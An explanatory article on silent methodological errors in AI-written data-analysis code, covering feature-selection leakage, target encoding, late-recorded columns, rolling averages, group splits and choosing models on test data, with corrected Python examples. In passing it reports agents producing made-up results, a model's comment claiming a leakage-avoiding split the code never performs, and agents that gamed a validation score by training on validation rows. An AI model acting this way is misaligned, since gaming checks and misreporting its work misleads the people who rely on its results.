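# Plausible but incorrect AI-generated code: silent methodological errors in modelling and feature construction

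## What a silent methodological error is

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a growing share of the code people use to analyse data and build predictive models. Some of this code runs without an error message but produces a believable wrong number, for example for the accuracy of a diagnostic tool or the effect of a job on income. When the number is wrong because the code uses the wrong rows, the wrong inputs, an unsuitable model or an unsound test, the fault is a silent methodological error.

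The short Python script below contains a silent methodological error. It imitates the answer of a language model asked to pick the 20 most useful features and test a classifier that uses them. The data are random numbers, so none of the features has any real predictive value.

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.feature_selection import SelectKBest, f_classif
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
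from sklearn.model_selection import cross_val_score

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
X = rng.standard_normal((100, 1000))   # 100 rows, 1,000 features
y = rng.integers(0, 2, 100)            # target: one coin flip per row

X_best = SelectKBest(f_classif, k=20).fit_transform(X, y)
scores = cross_val_score(LogisticRegression(), X_best, y, cv=5)
print(scores.mean())
```

### The script step by step

The script is a small pipeline, a sequence of steps from raw data to a reported result. A full pipeline loads the data, joins tables that share a column, builds features, splits the rows, fits a model and evaluates it. The model predicts the target, `y`, from input columns called features, of which `X` has 1,000. `SelectKBest` measures how strongly each feature is associated with the target and keeps the top 20. When the target has two values, these are the 20 features with the largest correlations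 with it, positive or negative.

The last step should estimate how well the model will do on new rows. Analysts usually divide their rows into training data to fit models, validation data to choose between them, and test data to measure the final choice once. They keep the test data separate because, as scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* explains, adjusting settings until the test score peaks lets knowledge of the test rows into the model. A table of 100 rows is too small to divide well this way, so the script uses cross-validation. It splits the rows into five folds of 20, fits the classifier on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. It reports the average of the five scores.

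On coin flips the true accuracy of any classifier is 0.5. KDnuggets' *7 Common Python Mistakes to Avoid in AI Workflows* describes an experiment with these same dimensions, and its score was 0.83. The remedy is to make the selection part of what each fold repeats:

```python
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline

model = make_pipeline(SelectKBest(f_classif, k=20), LogisticRegression())
print(cross_val_score(model, X, y, cv=5).mean())
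```

Now the selector works only with the 80 training rows of each fold, and in the KDnuggets experiment the score fell to 0.49. The documentation of scikit-learn, the library the script uses, gives a larger version of the experiment, with 200 rows, 10,000 noise features and 25 selected features. Selecting features on all rows gave a test accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.5 when they were selected on the training rows alone. Cross-validating the whole pipeline gave 0.43, give or take 0.05. With 50 test rows, chance typically moves a score by about 0.07, which is too little to explain 0.76.

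Selecting features on all the rows before cross-validation inflates the score because irrelevant features can correlate with the target by chance. Over 100 rows, an irrelevant feature typically has a correlation of about 1/√100 = 0.1 with the target, positive or negative. Among 1,000 such features, the 20 strongest have correlations beyond roughly 0.23 in either direction. The rows that each fold later holds out helped produce these correlations, so a classifier that adds up the 20 features does well on the held-out rows but would do no better than a coin flip on a 101st row. Selecting features inside each fold uses only the training rows, so the held-out rows do not share the chance correlations it picks up.

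The general name for this error is leakage, which means using information to build or choose a model when that information would not be available for real predictions or should have been reserved for the final test. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, lists above-chance accuracy on random labels as a sign of leakage through feature selection. The noise script is the simplest form of that check. It can reveal leakage because the correct score is known in advance to be 0.5, whereas the correct score on real data is unknown.

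### The definition and its neighbours

A silent methodological error is a wrong choice about data, features, model or evaluation in code that runs normally and returns a believable but incorrect result. The choice may be one that nobody noticed making. For example, someone writing a script like the one above may never consider which rows the selector should use, so the order of two lines determines it.

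The closest published term is "methodology bugs", which Samsonau (2026) uses in *scicode-lint* for faults in scientific Python code that produce plausible but incorrect results without causing a crash. The tool checks for 66 patterns, which cover somewhat more than the definition above. They include slow loops and missing random seeds, which can make an analysis slow or impossible to repeat exactly without making its result wrong.

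Crashes are the easiest faults to recognise because the program stops and prints a message. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code from seven language models, all revealed by a compiler or a failed run. Models also sometimes call library functions that do not exist, which usually causes a visible error too. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (2026) defines such hallucinations as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments were real. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) points out that the first run exposes them, and a system that runs its own code can then often fix them unaided. Willison sees the real risk in mistakes that the interpreter does not catch.

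An ordinary logic bug, such as a loop that skips the last item, can be just as silent, but finding it takes different knowledge. A programmer who knows no statistics can catch a logic bug by comparing the code with its specification. The noise script passes that comparison because the request was for 20 features and a cross-validated score, and the code delivers both. The distinction is not sharp, though. One of Samsonau's examples from before AI is a spreadsheet formula that left five countries out of an average in the economists Reinhart and Rogoff's work on public debt. The omission looks like a careless slip, but it is methodological by the definition above because it put the wrong rows into the result.

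Security flaws are a separate matter because they concern what an attacker can do with the code, and the result may still be correct. For example, KDnuggets mentions saved model files that run hidden commands when loaded, but the model in such a file can be sound and its score accurate.

### Defensible choices and harmless mistakes

The word "wrong" in the definition needs a limit, because competent analysts disagree. In a 2018 study, 29 teams received the same data and were asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with data-analysis agents, which are language models that write code, run it, read the output and revise until they deliver an answer. The agents tested fixed hypotheses on three datasets in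 4,946 runs. Another language model audited the record of each run and passed 67% of them. The runs that passed still produced conflicting results. On a question about television news and political views, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of control variables and how the agent pooled election years.

These disagreements are not errors under the definition, because each analyst can give reasons for their choice of control variables, and a reader who knows which variables were used knows what the estimate means. No analyst can defend a number that doesn't measure what it is labelled as measuring. The 0.83 from the noise experiment is labelled "accuracy on unseen rows", and no school of statistics would accept it as that. Some of the runs that the auditor rejected had this kind of fault, since they estimated a different quantity from the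 one in their instructions, while others had made-up results.

The share of rejected runs is a poor guide to ordinary use, however, because two of the five sets of instructions pushed the agents to look for supporting evidence. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs under those two sets, compared with 21 to 23% under the other three. Bertran and colleagues also concede that any line between reasonable and unreasonable analyses depends on the standards someone chooses. A defensible choice stops being defensible when the analyst makes it to get a preferred result. Running ten reasonable versions and reporting only the most favourable is a wrong choice about evaluation, even if each version would pass by itself.

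Other choices are plainly wrong but have almost no effect on the result. Many scripts rescale each feature before fitting by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Computing these from all rows, including test rows, breaks the same rule as the noise script. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared analyses of eight datasets with and without the mistake, using identical splits. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rescaling on all rows changed AUC by −0.01 percentage points on average, effectively zero. Selecting features on all rows, after Sharma had added noise features to each table, raised it by 1.93 points.

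Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found rescaling just as harmless in a collection of 2,047 datasets. Even selecting features on all rows had almost no effect on tables of the usual proportions, though it added 0.018 to AUC when there were many features relative to rows. The shape of the tables explains the difference from the noise script. The noise table has ten features for every row, whereas the median dataset in Roth's collection has about 1,900 rows and 18 features. Chance correlations over 1,900 rows are typically about 0.02, and 18 features provide few of them to select from.

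Code that language models actually wrote shows the same unevenness. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, had models small enough to run on a researcher's own computer prepare data from a British cohort study, then compared the output cell by cell with a version by human researchers. The weakest model to produce usable output, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings. In the income variable, they gave a set of missing values the code 1 where the right code was −1. That was enough to reverse a finding: the income difference at age 32 between people who had been in paid work at 19 and everyone else went from −£38.64 to £10.60. The scripts also mishandled missing values in the variable for sex, yet the estimated difference in body mass index between men and women barely moved, from −0.68 to −0.66. (The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced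 all six of the regression coefficients that the researchers checked.)

A silent methodological error by definition produces an incorrect result, so a wrong choice that doesn't affect the result is not one. Such a choice is still risky, because the same line of code can be harmless on one table and add 0.34 to the accuracy on another. Whether there is an error depends on the code, the data and the question together. A reviewer who has only the code can tell that a choice was wrong but not how much it affected the result, so counting wrong choices can overstate the number of wrong results.

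### Before language models, and since

People made these errors long before language models did. In 2002 Ambroise and McLachlan examined analyses with fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 features. According to *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, part of an online textbook, cross-validation after feature selection gave error rates close to zero, while samples held out from the start gave rates 15 to 20% higher. In one case the error stayed at zero even with scrambled labels, as in the noise script. Leakage has persisted since then. Roth cites a running survey that lists 648 papers with it, and Nixon and colleagues cite a recent check of leading economics and political science journals that found coding errors of some kind in a quarter of the papers.

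Developers now produce more code and read less of it closely. For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people in technology jobs, almost all in software engineering, in October 2025. Respondents estimated that AI accounted for 42% of the code they committed, and only 48% said they always verified that code first. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports similar findings from a later survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said that each developer now submits at least 25% more changes for review than before AI tools, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. About a quarter (26%) were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored this survey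 and stands to benefit if review processes appear overloaded.

In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws an earlier recommendation to review every line of generated code. Osmani still wants every change to get some review and a person to be accountable for the decision to ship it, but now accepts that an agent can do much of the reading.

All of this evidence concerns software teams, which have a code review process, even if it can be overloaded. Most research code comes from scientists who, as Samsonau notes, rarely have access to expert code review.

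## Features that contain the answer

The noise script leaked because it chose its features using rows that it later tested on. Leakage can also occur when a feature contains part of the target or records something that happened only because of the target. It can also occur when one of two nearly identical rows is in the training set and the other is in the test set.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort the routes into eight types, which fall into three groups:

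- Training and test data mix. The analyst has no test set at all, preprocesses both sets together, selects features on both, or leaves in duplicate rows that land on both sides.
- The model uses a feature that it should not have. This group has a single type, because only knowledge of the field can settle which features are legitimate.
- The test data differ from the cases that the claim is about. Some test rows may be older than the training rows, or come from the same people, or form an unrepresentative sample, as in a study of autism that left out the borderline cases.

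An unrepresentative sample is leakage only in a loose sense, since no information passes from the test rows to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage because it also makes a model look better than it is.

### The count of affected papers

Kapoor and Narayanan collect reviews in which specialists report errors in their own field, and add up the affected papers. In an early version of this work, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), they counted 329 papers in 17 fields. The journal version of August 2023 has 294, also in 17 fields. The latest figure, from a table dated May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields. It comes from a running list they keep on a Princeton University web page with the same title as the 2022 version.

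Much of the growth is because the running list draws on 41 reviews, while the journal version draws on 22. One review of 171 law papers contributes 156 of the 648. Of the 41 reviews, 14 report papers without separate test data, 11 report training and test rows that depend on each other, and 7 report illegitimate features.

The total is not an error rate, because nobody drew a sample from all papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound. Fields use different names for the same mistake, so a search misses some reviews, and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The reviews appeared between 2001 and 2024, so people probably wrote nearly all of the code behind these papers.

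### How much each kind adds

To compare how much damage different leaks do, Roth ran each dataset through five-fold cross-validation twice, once cleanly and once with a single leak, using the same folds and random seed. The change in AUC is the leaky score minus the clean one. Roth also reports an effect size, d_z, which is the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across datasets. A small change can therefore have a large d_z if nearly every dataset shows a similar change.

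| Leak | Mean change in AUC | d_z | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all rows (logistic regression) | 0.000 | −0.02 | 2,047 |
| Scaling, encoding and compressing features on all rows | −0.007 | −0.15 | 2,047 |
| Encoding categories by average target on all rows | +0.021 | 0.46 | 1,208 |
| Copies of test rows in the training data, at a rate of 10% | up to +0.026 | 0.37 to 1.11 | 989 to 2,047 |
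| Random split of rows that have a time order | +0.023 | not given | 14 |
| Random split of rows that belong to groups | +0.01 | not given | 1 |

Choosing the best of ten models by their test scores added 0.040, more than any of these. Roth's summary puts the effect of scaling before the split, the mistake textbooks warn about most, and of every similar preprocessing leak within 0.005 of zero. The chained version in the second row of the table falls outside that range, but it lowered the score.

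The ranking may be missing the worst cases. Its last two rows rest on 14 datasets and one dataset, respectively, because public benchmark tables have usually lost their timestamps and customer numbers. It has no row for columns recorded after the outcome. An experimenter can add a scaling mistake to any table, but finding such a column requires knowing how the data were produced, and both Roth and Sharma left these columns out of their experiments.

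Roth used Claude as a principal tool for the analysis and code and has not yet released the raw results, so Sharma's separate experiments are a useful check. The two sets of results agree on the order of magnitude wherever they overlap.

### Scaling or imputing before the split

Imputing means filling in missing entries, for example with the median of the column. A script that does this first and splits afterwards computes its medians, means and standard deviations partly from test rows:

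```python
# wrong: the test rows help to set the medians, means and spreads
X_filled = SimpleImputer(strategy="median").fit_transform(X_raw)
X_scaled = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X_filled)
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_scaled, y, test_size=0.2, random_state=0)
model = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)

# corrected: split first, then learn everything from the training rows
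X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_raw, y, test_size=0.2, random_state=0)
model = make_pipeline(
    SimpleImputer(strategy="median"), StandardScaler(), LogisticRegression()
)
model.fit(X_train, y_train)
```

The mistake hardly matters for scaling. In a table of 1,900 rows, about the median in Roth's collection, each fold trains on 1,520 rows, and the mean of all the rows typically differs from the mean of the training rows by about 1% of a standard deviation. Using the wrong mean shifts every row by the same amount, whatever its target, so it cannot help a model tell positive rows from negative ones. Roth found only a slight effect even on very small tables, +0.005 at 50 rows and none at 500.

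Median imputation seemed just as harmless in Sharma's experiments, changing AUC by −0.11 percentage points when Sharma deleted 20% of the entries at random and replaced them with column medians. This is a mild case, because entries in real tables often go missing for a reason, and many imputation methods predict a missing entry from all the other columns. If a script gives such a method the whole table, including the target, the filled-in values contain information about the target.

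Joint imputation has turned up in civil war research whose main finding was wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that came with complete code and data. Four had leaks, and only those four claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted features. One had imputed training and test data together, two had misused an already imputed dataset, and one had used stand-ins for the target as features. Correcting the leaks eliminated the complex models' advantage in three papers and shrank it from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

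It is still good advice to split the data before preprocessing, and the corrected code takes no extra work. But a reviewer with little time should check what the preprocessing step computes before checking whether it ran too early. Computing a feature's mean or median before the split is a minor problem, while computing anything from the target is a serious one.

### Encoding a category by its average target

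Most models need numbers, so a script has to convert a column such as "city" or "customer ID". For columns with many categories, a popular method is target encoding, which replaces each category with the average target value of its rows. If the target is 1 for customers who left and 0 for those who stayed, a city where 30% of customers left becomes 0.3.

Averages over a few rows are noisy, so the usual formula pulls them towards the overall average. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, give it in this form, here with simpler letters:

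```
encoding = (S + a·p) / (c + a)
```

Smoothed target encoding replaces a category with (S + ap)/(c + a), where c is the number of rows in the category, S is the sum of their targets, p is the overall average target, and a is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula pulls the encoding towards p. Each row's own target is part of S, with a weight of 1/(c + a) in the encoding. If the script computes the encoding on the whole table, this is also true of the test rows, so each test row's encoded feature contains a fraction of the target the model is supposed to predict.

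The fraction is largest when every category has one row. Suppose the column is a customer ID, every ID is unique, half of the customers left, and a = 1. A customer who left gets (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 1) = 0.75, and one who stayed gets (0 + 0.5)/(1 + 1) = 0.25. A cut-off between the two values classifies every row correctly, including every test row, so the feature's AUC on the test set is 1. A new customer has no rows in the table, so c and S are both 0 and the formula returns p = 0.5. Because every new customer gets this value, the feature's AUC on new customers is only 0.5.

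In code, the error fits on one line:

```python
# wrong: each row's own target goes into its feature, test rows included
df["id_rate"] = df.groupby("customer_id")["left"].transform("mean")
train, test = train_test_split(df, random_state=0)

# corrected: split first, then encode
train, test = train_test_split(df, random_state=0)
encoder = TargetEncoder()
train_rate = encoder.fit_transform(train[["customer_id"]], train["left"])
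test_rate = encoder.transform(test[["customer_id"]])
```

The incorrect line of code applies no smoothing (a = 0), so when every ID is unique, the new column is an exact copy of the target.

Real columns lie between this extreme and a column with a few large categories. Sharma added a category unrelated to the target to eight datasets and encoded it using all rows. With about two rows per category, the AUC of logistic regression rose by an average of 5.87 percentage points. It rose by 2.87 points with five rows per category, 1.24 with ten and 0.61 with fifty, roughly in line with the weight 1/c. A bigger table does not prevent this inflation if it also has more categories. The largest of Sharma's datasets, with 6,366 rows, had the greatest inflation, at 9.79 points with five rows per category.

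Sharma's average across all datasets and three kinds of model was 2.42 points. Roth's average for categories that were in the data from the start was +0.021, or 2.1 points, and the score rose in 80% of those datasets. Results varied widely around these averages. Roth's d_z of 0.46 implies a standard deviation of about 0.046, roughly twice the mean.

The gap that Sharma measured may be somewhat too large, because the clean version has a flaw of its own. It encodes each training row from the labels of the other rows in its category, and Prokhorenkova and colleagues show that this still leaks the row's own label. If a column has the same value in all 100 training rows and 40 of them are positive, each positive row is encoded as 39/99, or 0.394, and each negative row as 40/99, or 0.404. A cut-off at 0.4 then separates the training rows perfectly, although the column contains no information. A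 model that learns this false pattern does worse on new rows, so the clean score may have been too low.

Analysts who split the data first can still run into this problem. If the encoder uses the training rows' own targets, the model relies too heavily on the encoded column, even though no test targets have leaked. scikit-learn's *Target Encoder's Internal Cross fitting* demonstrates this on 50,000 artificial rows with one useful column and two useless ones, one of which has a nearly unique value in each row. Without cross fitting, R², the share of the target's variation that the model explains, was 0.86 on the training rows and 0.63 on the test rows. With cross fitting, which encodes each fold of the training rows using the other folds, it was 0.80 and 0.79. Skipping cross fitting produces a worse model, but the test score is still valid, so an analyst can detect the error by comparing the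 two scores, which doesn't work when the encoder is fitted on the whole table.

The careless version is easy to write because it follows the usual pattern for scaling data, where a script correctly calls `fit` on the training rows and then `transform` on the training and test rows. With a `TargetEncoder`, the same two calls skip cross fitting for the training rows. scikit-learn's *TargetEncoder* discourages calling `fit` for this reason and recommends `fit_transform`, as in the corrected code above. CatBoost, a widely used modelling library, instead puts the training rows in random order and encodes each one using only the rows before it, so a row's own target is never used to encode it.

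### A column recorded after the outcome

Target encoding builds the answer into a feature. Some tables already contain the answer because somebody filled in a column after the event that the model is meant to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from features that included the use of drugs for high blood pressure, which doctors prescribe after the diagnosis.

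```python
# wrong: every column except the target
X = patients.drop(columns=["hypertension"])

# corrected: only what the clinic knows before the diagnosis
known_before = ["age", "sex", "bmi", "smoker", "family_history"]
X = patients[known_before]
```

In a hypothetical dataset, 80% of patients with the diagnosis take such drugs, and 2% of the others take them for other conditions. The drug column alone would then have an AUC of 0.89. But the column is almost always empty for people who have not yet been diagnosed, so the model lacks its best feature for the people who need a prediction.

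The usual protections don't help, because the drug column is the same in the training and test rows. The analyst can split first, put every step in a pipeline and cross-validate correctly, and still get 0.89. Anyone who doesn't know when each column gets its value can't see that the corrected code is safer than the wrong code. A column called `bp_meds` could hold prescriptions from years ago, which might be legitimate, or those from the visit at which the doctor made the diagnosis.

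Whether a feature leaks the answer depends on both the column and when the prediction is made. A hospital's length-of-stay column is a fair feature for predicting at discharge whether a patient will return, but it is a leak in a model meant to predict at admission, because length of stay is not known until discharge. Whoever writes the code has to establish the time of prediction first, then check whether each column's value existed by then.

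Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form for this purpose. Some questions require the researcher to argue that every feature, or group of similar features, is legitimate. Kapoor and Narayanan applied the form to the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed the leak in each. They acknowledge that people can fill it in wrongly, that nobody can check the answers without the code and data, and that a reviewer needs some training in machine learning to judge them.

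### A rolling average that includes later days

In data with a time order, a column can be legitimate for the past and a leak for the present. A shop that wants to predict today's sales may use the average of the last seven days, and the code for this has two easy ways to go wrong:

```python
sales = sales.sort_values("date")

# wrong: the window runs from three days before to three days after
sales["avg_7d"] = sales["units"].rolling(7, center=True).mean()

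# still wrong: the window ends today, and today's sales are the target
sales["avg_7d"] = sales["units"].rolling(7).mean()

# corrected: the window ends yesterday
sales["avg_7d"] = sales["units"].shift(1).rolling(7).mean()
```

The error in the second version is harder to spot because the average includes no future days. Suppose sales vary at random from day to day, so nothing can predict them and the true R² is zero. A seven-day average that includes today still has a correlation of 1/√7, or 0.38, with today's sales, which gives an R² of 0.14. If the table also contains the sales of each of the previous six days, a linear model can multiply the average by seven, subtract those six days and recover today's sales exactly. For a forecast one week ahead, even the third version leaks, so the shift must be 7.

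*ML2B* (Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which language models write complete machine-learning pipelines, includes an example of this error. The task was to predict the air pressure in a medical ventilator from its settings. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote code that used the pressure one and two steps earlier as features, although the pressure is unknown at every step in real use. The script crashed because the benchmark withholds the target from the rows that need predictions, so the pressure column was missing. If the whole table had been in one file, the test rows would have included the earlier pressures, and the script would have run and achieved an excellent score.

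The split itself can also let the future in. `train_test_split` shuffles rows by default, so a model trains on some days in December and takes its test on days in June. The correction is a cut-off date:

```python
# wrong: past and future mixed on both sides
train, test = train_test_split(sales, random_state=0)

# corrected: train on the past, test on what came later
train = sales[sales["date"] < "2026-07-01"]
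test = sales[sales["date"] >= "2026-07-01"]
```

The cut-off date does not correct a faulty rolling average, because the average in each test row still includes that row's own sales and perhaps those of later days.

Roth's +0.023 measures only the effect of how the data were split. Testing in time order trains the early folds on few rows, which by itself lowers the score, so Roth compared it with a random split that used folds of the same sizes. As a control, 92 datasets of currency prices, which should have no exploitable pattern over time, showed a change of −0.006. Only 8 of the 14 datasets with real timestamps showed any inflation, so a few of them account for much of the average. The largest figure, for credit card fraud, was +0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but only +0.013 on all 284,000. Roth warns that features that use future data, such as faulty rolling averages, can inflate a score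 far more than this experiment could detect.

### Rows from one patient on both sides of the split

Medical tables often have several rows per person, such as repeated scans. A random split treats them as unrelated:

```python
# wrong: scans of the same patient land on both sides
train, test = train_test_split(scans, test_size=0.2, random_state=0)

# corrected: each patient goes to one side as a whole
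splitter = GroupShuffleSplit(n_splits=1, test_size=0.2, random_state=0)
train_idx, test_idx = next(splitter.split(scans, groups=scans["patient_id"]))
train, test = scans.iloc[train_idx], scans.iloc[test_idx]
```

If each patient has five scans and a random fifth of all scans go into the test set, the chance that a test scan's four companions all land there too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Almost every test scan therefore comes from a patient who is also in the training data. A model can score well by identifying the patient, from anatomy or the quirks of one scanner, and reproducing that patient's diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study with this fault. The study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but it tested the model on patients from the training data.

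The same patients can appear in both the training and test data if a hospital wants to predict the next reading of patients it already follows, provided the test readings are the later ones. The split has to match the claim made about the model. Splitting by group also requires knowing what the groups are, and an ID column does not always show them. For example, proteins in the same family are related in a similar way to scans of one patient.

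Roth's only measurement of this leak, +0.01, comes from a dataset of advertisement clicks. Experiments with copied rows better show how large the effect can be, since a copy is the extreme case of a related row. When Sharma copied a fifth of the test rows into the training data, AUC rose by 2.55 points for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and by 0.65 for logistic regression. Roth found the same pattern across six kinds of model. The effect was weakest in naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as unrelated, and strongest in single decision trees, which can keep dividing the training data until they have memorised every row. Models that can memorise more therefore gain more when the same patient appears in both the training and test data.

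Some scripts create the copies themselves. When one outcome is rare, analysts often repeat its rows to balance the table, which is called oversampling. If they do this before the split, copies of the same row end up in both the training and test sets. In Roth's experiments, oversampling before the split added 0.247 to AUC on tables of 50 rows and 0.069 on tables of 2,000. SMOTE, a popular variant that blends existing rows to generate new ones, inflated scores just as much as copying. Balancing only the training rows, after the split, avoids the problem.

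The ventilator task also has groups, since each breath contributes many rows. In another script from the benchmark, a comment by GPT-4.1-mini describes a split by breath "to avoid leakage". The next comment describes training a single model on all the data "for simplicity", and the code does that. The script imports the tool for a grouped split but never uses it.

### Leaks in AI-written pipelines

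Trofimova and colleagues also searched systematically for leaks in 2,520 submissions to 15 prediction competitions, which GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote from instructions in 14 languages. All three models date from 2025 and are well behind today's best. A static analysis tool, which checks code without running it, flagged fewer than 10% of the submissions. The researchers dismissed the warnings in 81 submissions as false alarms because they concerned the function that trains the model, which never receives the rows to be predicted. They dismissed another 33 because the warnings concerned trivial functions with a single input. The remaining flagged submissions, roughly 100 or about 4% of the total, may contain real leaks.

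The 4% rate is unlikely to hold in everyday use, because the benchmark's format prevents most preprocessing of the training and new rows together. Each submission had to have separate functions for training, for preparing the new rows and for predicting, and the new rows arrived only after training. Kapoor and Narayanan make a related point about modelling competitions, where the organisers withhold the test data. A scientist usually has the entire table from the start, as does a data-analysis agent that receives it as one file.

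The tool also looks for only a few kinds of leak. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an editor extension built on the same analysis, lists three: training on test rows, preprocessing training and test rows together, and using the same test rows repeatedly. Target encoding on the whole table belongs to the second kind. The late column, the rolling average and the shared patient belong to none. The tool follows data from one variable to the next, so it cannot distinguish a column of prescriptions from a column of ages. It also cannot detect that two rows have the same patient number, because it never opens the table. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) acknowledges a similar limit in a programming interface that blocks several leaks as the code runs: the interface cannot recognise a feature that holds the target under another name.

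Even the rule for false alarms can dismiss a warning about a real leak. The rule is sound for leaks between the training rows and the new rows, since the training function never receives the new rows. But the ventilator script turned earlier pressures into features inside its training function, so the rule would have dismissed a warning about that line if the tool had raised one.

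## Choosing the winner on the test data

A test score can mislead even when no test data leaks into training. Suppose an analyst fits several models on the training rows and scores each on the test rows. Each score, taken alone, is a fair estimate of how well that model will do on new rows. The error comes when the analyst picks the model with the highest test score and reports that score as its accuracy.

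```python
models = [LogisticRegression(), RandomForestClassifier(), GradientBoostingClassifier()]

# wrong: picks the winner by test score, then reports the same score
scores = [m.fit(X_train, y_train).score(X_test, y_test) for m in models]
print(max(scores))

# corrected: picks by validation score, then uses the test rows once
X_fit, X_val, y_fit, y_val = train_test_split(X_train, y_train, random_state=0)
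best = max(models, key=lambda m: m.fit(X_fit, y_fit).score(X_val, y_val))
print(best.fit(X_train, y_train).score(X_test, y_test))
```

The model with the highest score is usually both good and lucky on the test rows, and the luck does not carry over to new rows. In the corrected version, the winner's validation score is too high for the same reason, but its test score is not, because the analyst chose the model without using the test data.

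### The best of 20 equal models

If 20 models each classify 80% of new cases correctly and are scored on a test set of 1,000 rows, each score varies by chance with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points. About one score in 20 will be more than 1.64 standard errors above the true value, or above 82.1%. If the 20 scores are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds 82.1% is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

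The expected value of the best score is approximately:

```
best score = p + e · √(p(1 − p) / n)
```

Here p is the true accuracy, n is the number of test rows, K is the number of models, and e is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 models, e is 1.87, so the best model will score about 80 + 1.87 × 1.26 = 82.4% on the test data. On new rows it will get 80%, like the other 19. The table gives the inflation in percentage points for other cases with a true accuracy of 80%.

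| Models compared | 100 test rows | 1,000 test rows | 10,000 test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The size of the test set affects the inflation more than the number of models does. With 1,000 test rows, going from 20 models to 100 adds less than a point, while cutting the test set to 100 rows triples the inflation. Roth, whose best-of-ten comparison added 0.040 to AUC, also found that the inflation grew only with the logarithm of the number of models.

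The scores of real models are inflated less than the formula predicts, because models trained on the same rows tend to misclassify the same test rows, which makes their scores correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). On a yes-or-no target, two models with 80% accuracy and independent errors disagree on 32% of rows. If every pair among 20 models with that accuracy disagrees on only 3.2%, ρ is 0.9, and the inflation on 1,000 rows falls from 2.4 points to about 0.7.

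Real models also differ in quality. If the true accuracies of the 20 models vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and their chance errors are independent, the top scorer will score about 86.1% on the test data and have a true accuracy of about 85.2%. In this case, choosing by test score finds a good model, and the only mistake is to report 86.1% as if it were the only model tested.

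A reader can correct for the inflation only if the analyst reports how many models they tried. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of 24 AI systems that do research, found that 67% disclosed the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them.

### Reusing the same rows in an automated search

A person might compare ten models, but a data-analysis agent can write and score hundreds of scripts in a day. If the agent scores them all on one large, fixed set of rows, chance alone still inflates the winner's score only slightly. Bertran, Aaron Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Each agent could submit up to 50 models per task and learned only whether each one beat the best so far. On five classification tasks, the winning models' validation accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points from their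 accuracy on rows kept out of the search. Agents that saw the full numerical scores, in runs of up to several hundred iterations, did not visibly overfit either.

The gaps are small partly because yes-or-no answers reveal little about the validation rows. By the seventh improvement in 50 submissions, an agent could have received any of about 14 million sequences of answers, so at worst it is choosing among 14 million models. Because inflation grows slowly with the number of models, Bertran and colleagues' general bound on the gap is only 4.7 points for 5,000 validation rows.

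Their validation sets were also large, with 5,000 to 50,000 rows. By the formula above, picking the best of even 50 independent models with 80% accuracy would inflate the score by only about 1.3 points on 5,000 rows. The inflation would be much larger on a medical table with 100 rows.

The gaps grew when agents could read the validation rows themselves. In a deliberately extreme test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents these rows and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen rows, often because the agent had trained on the validation rows.

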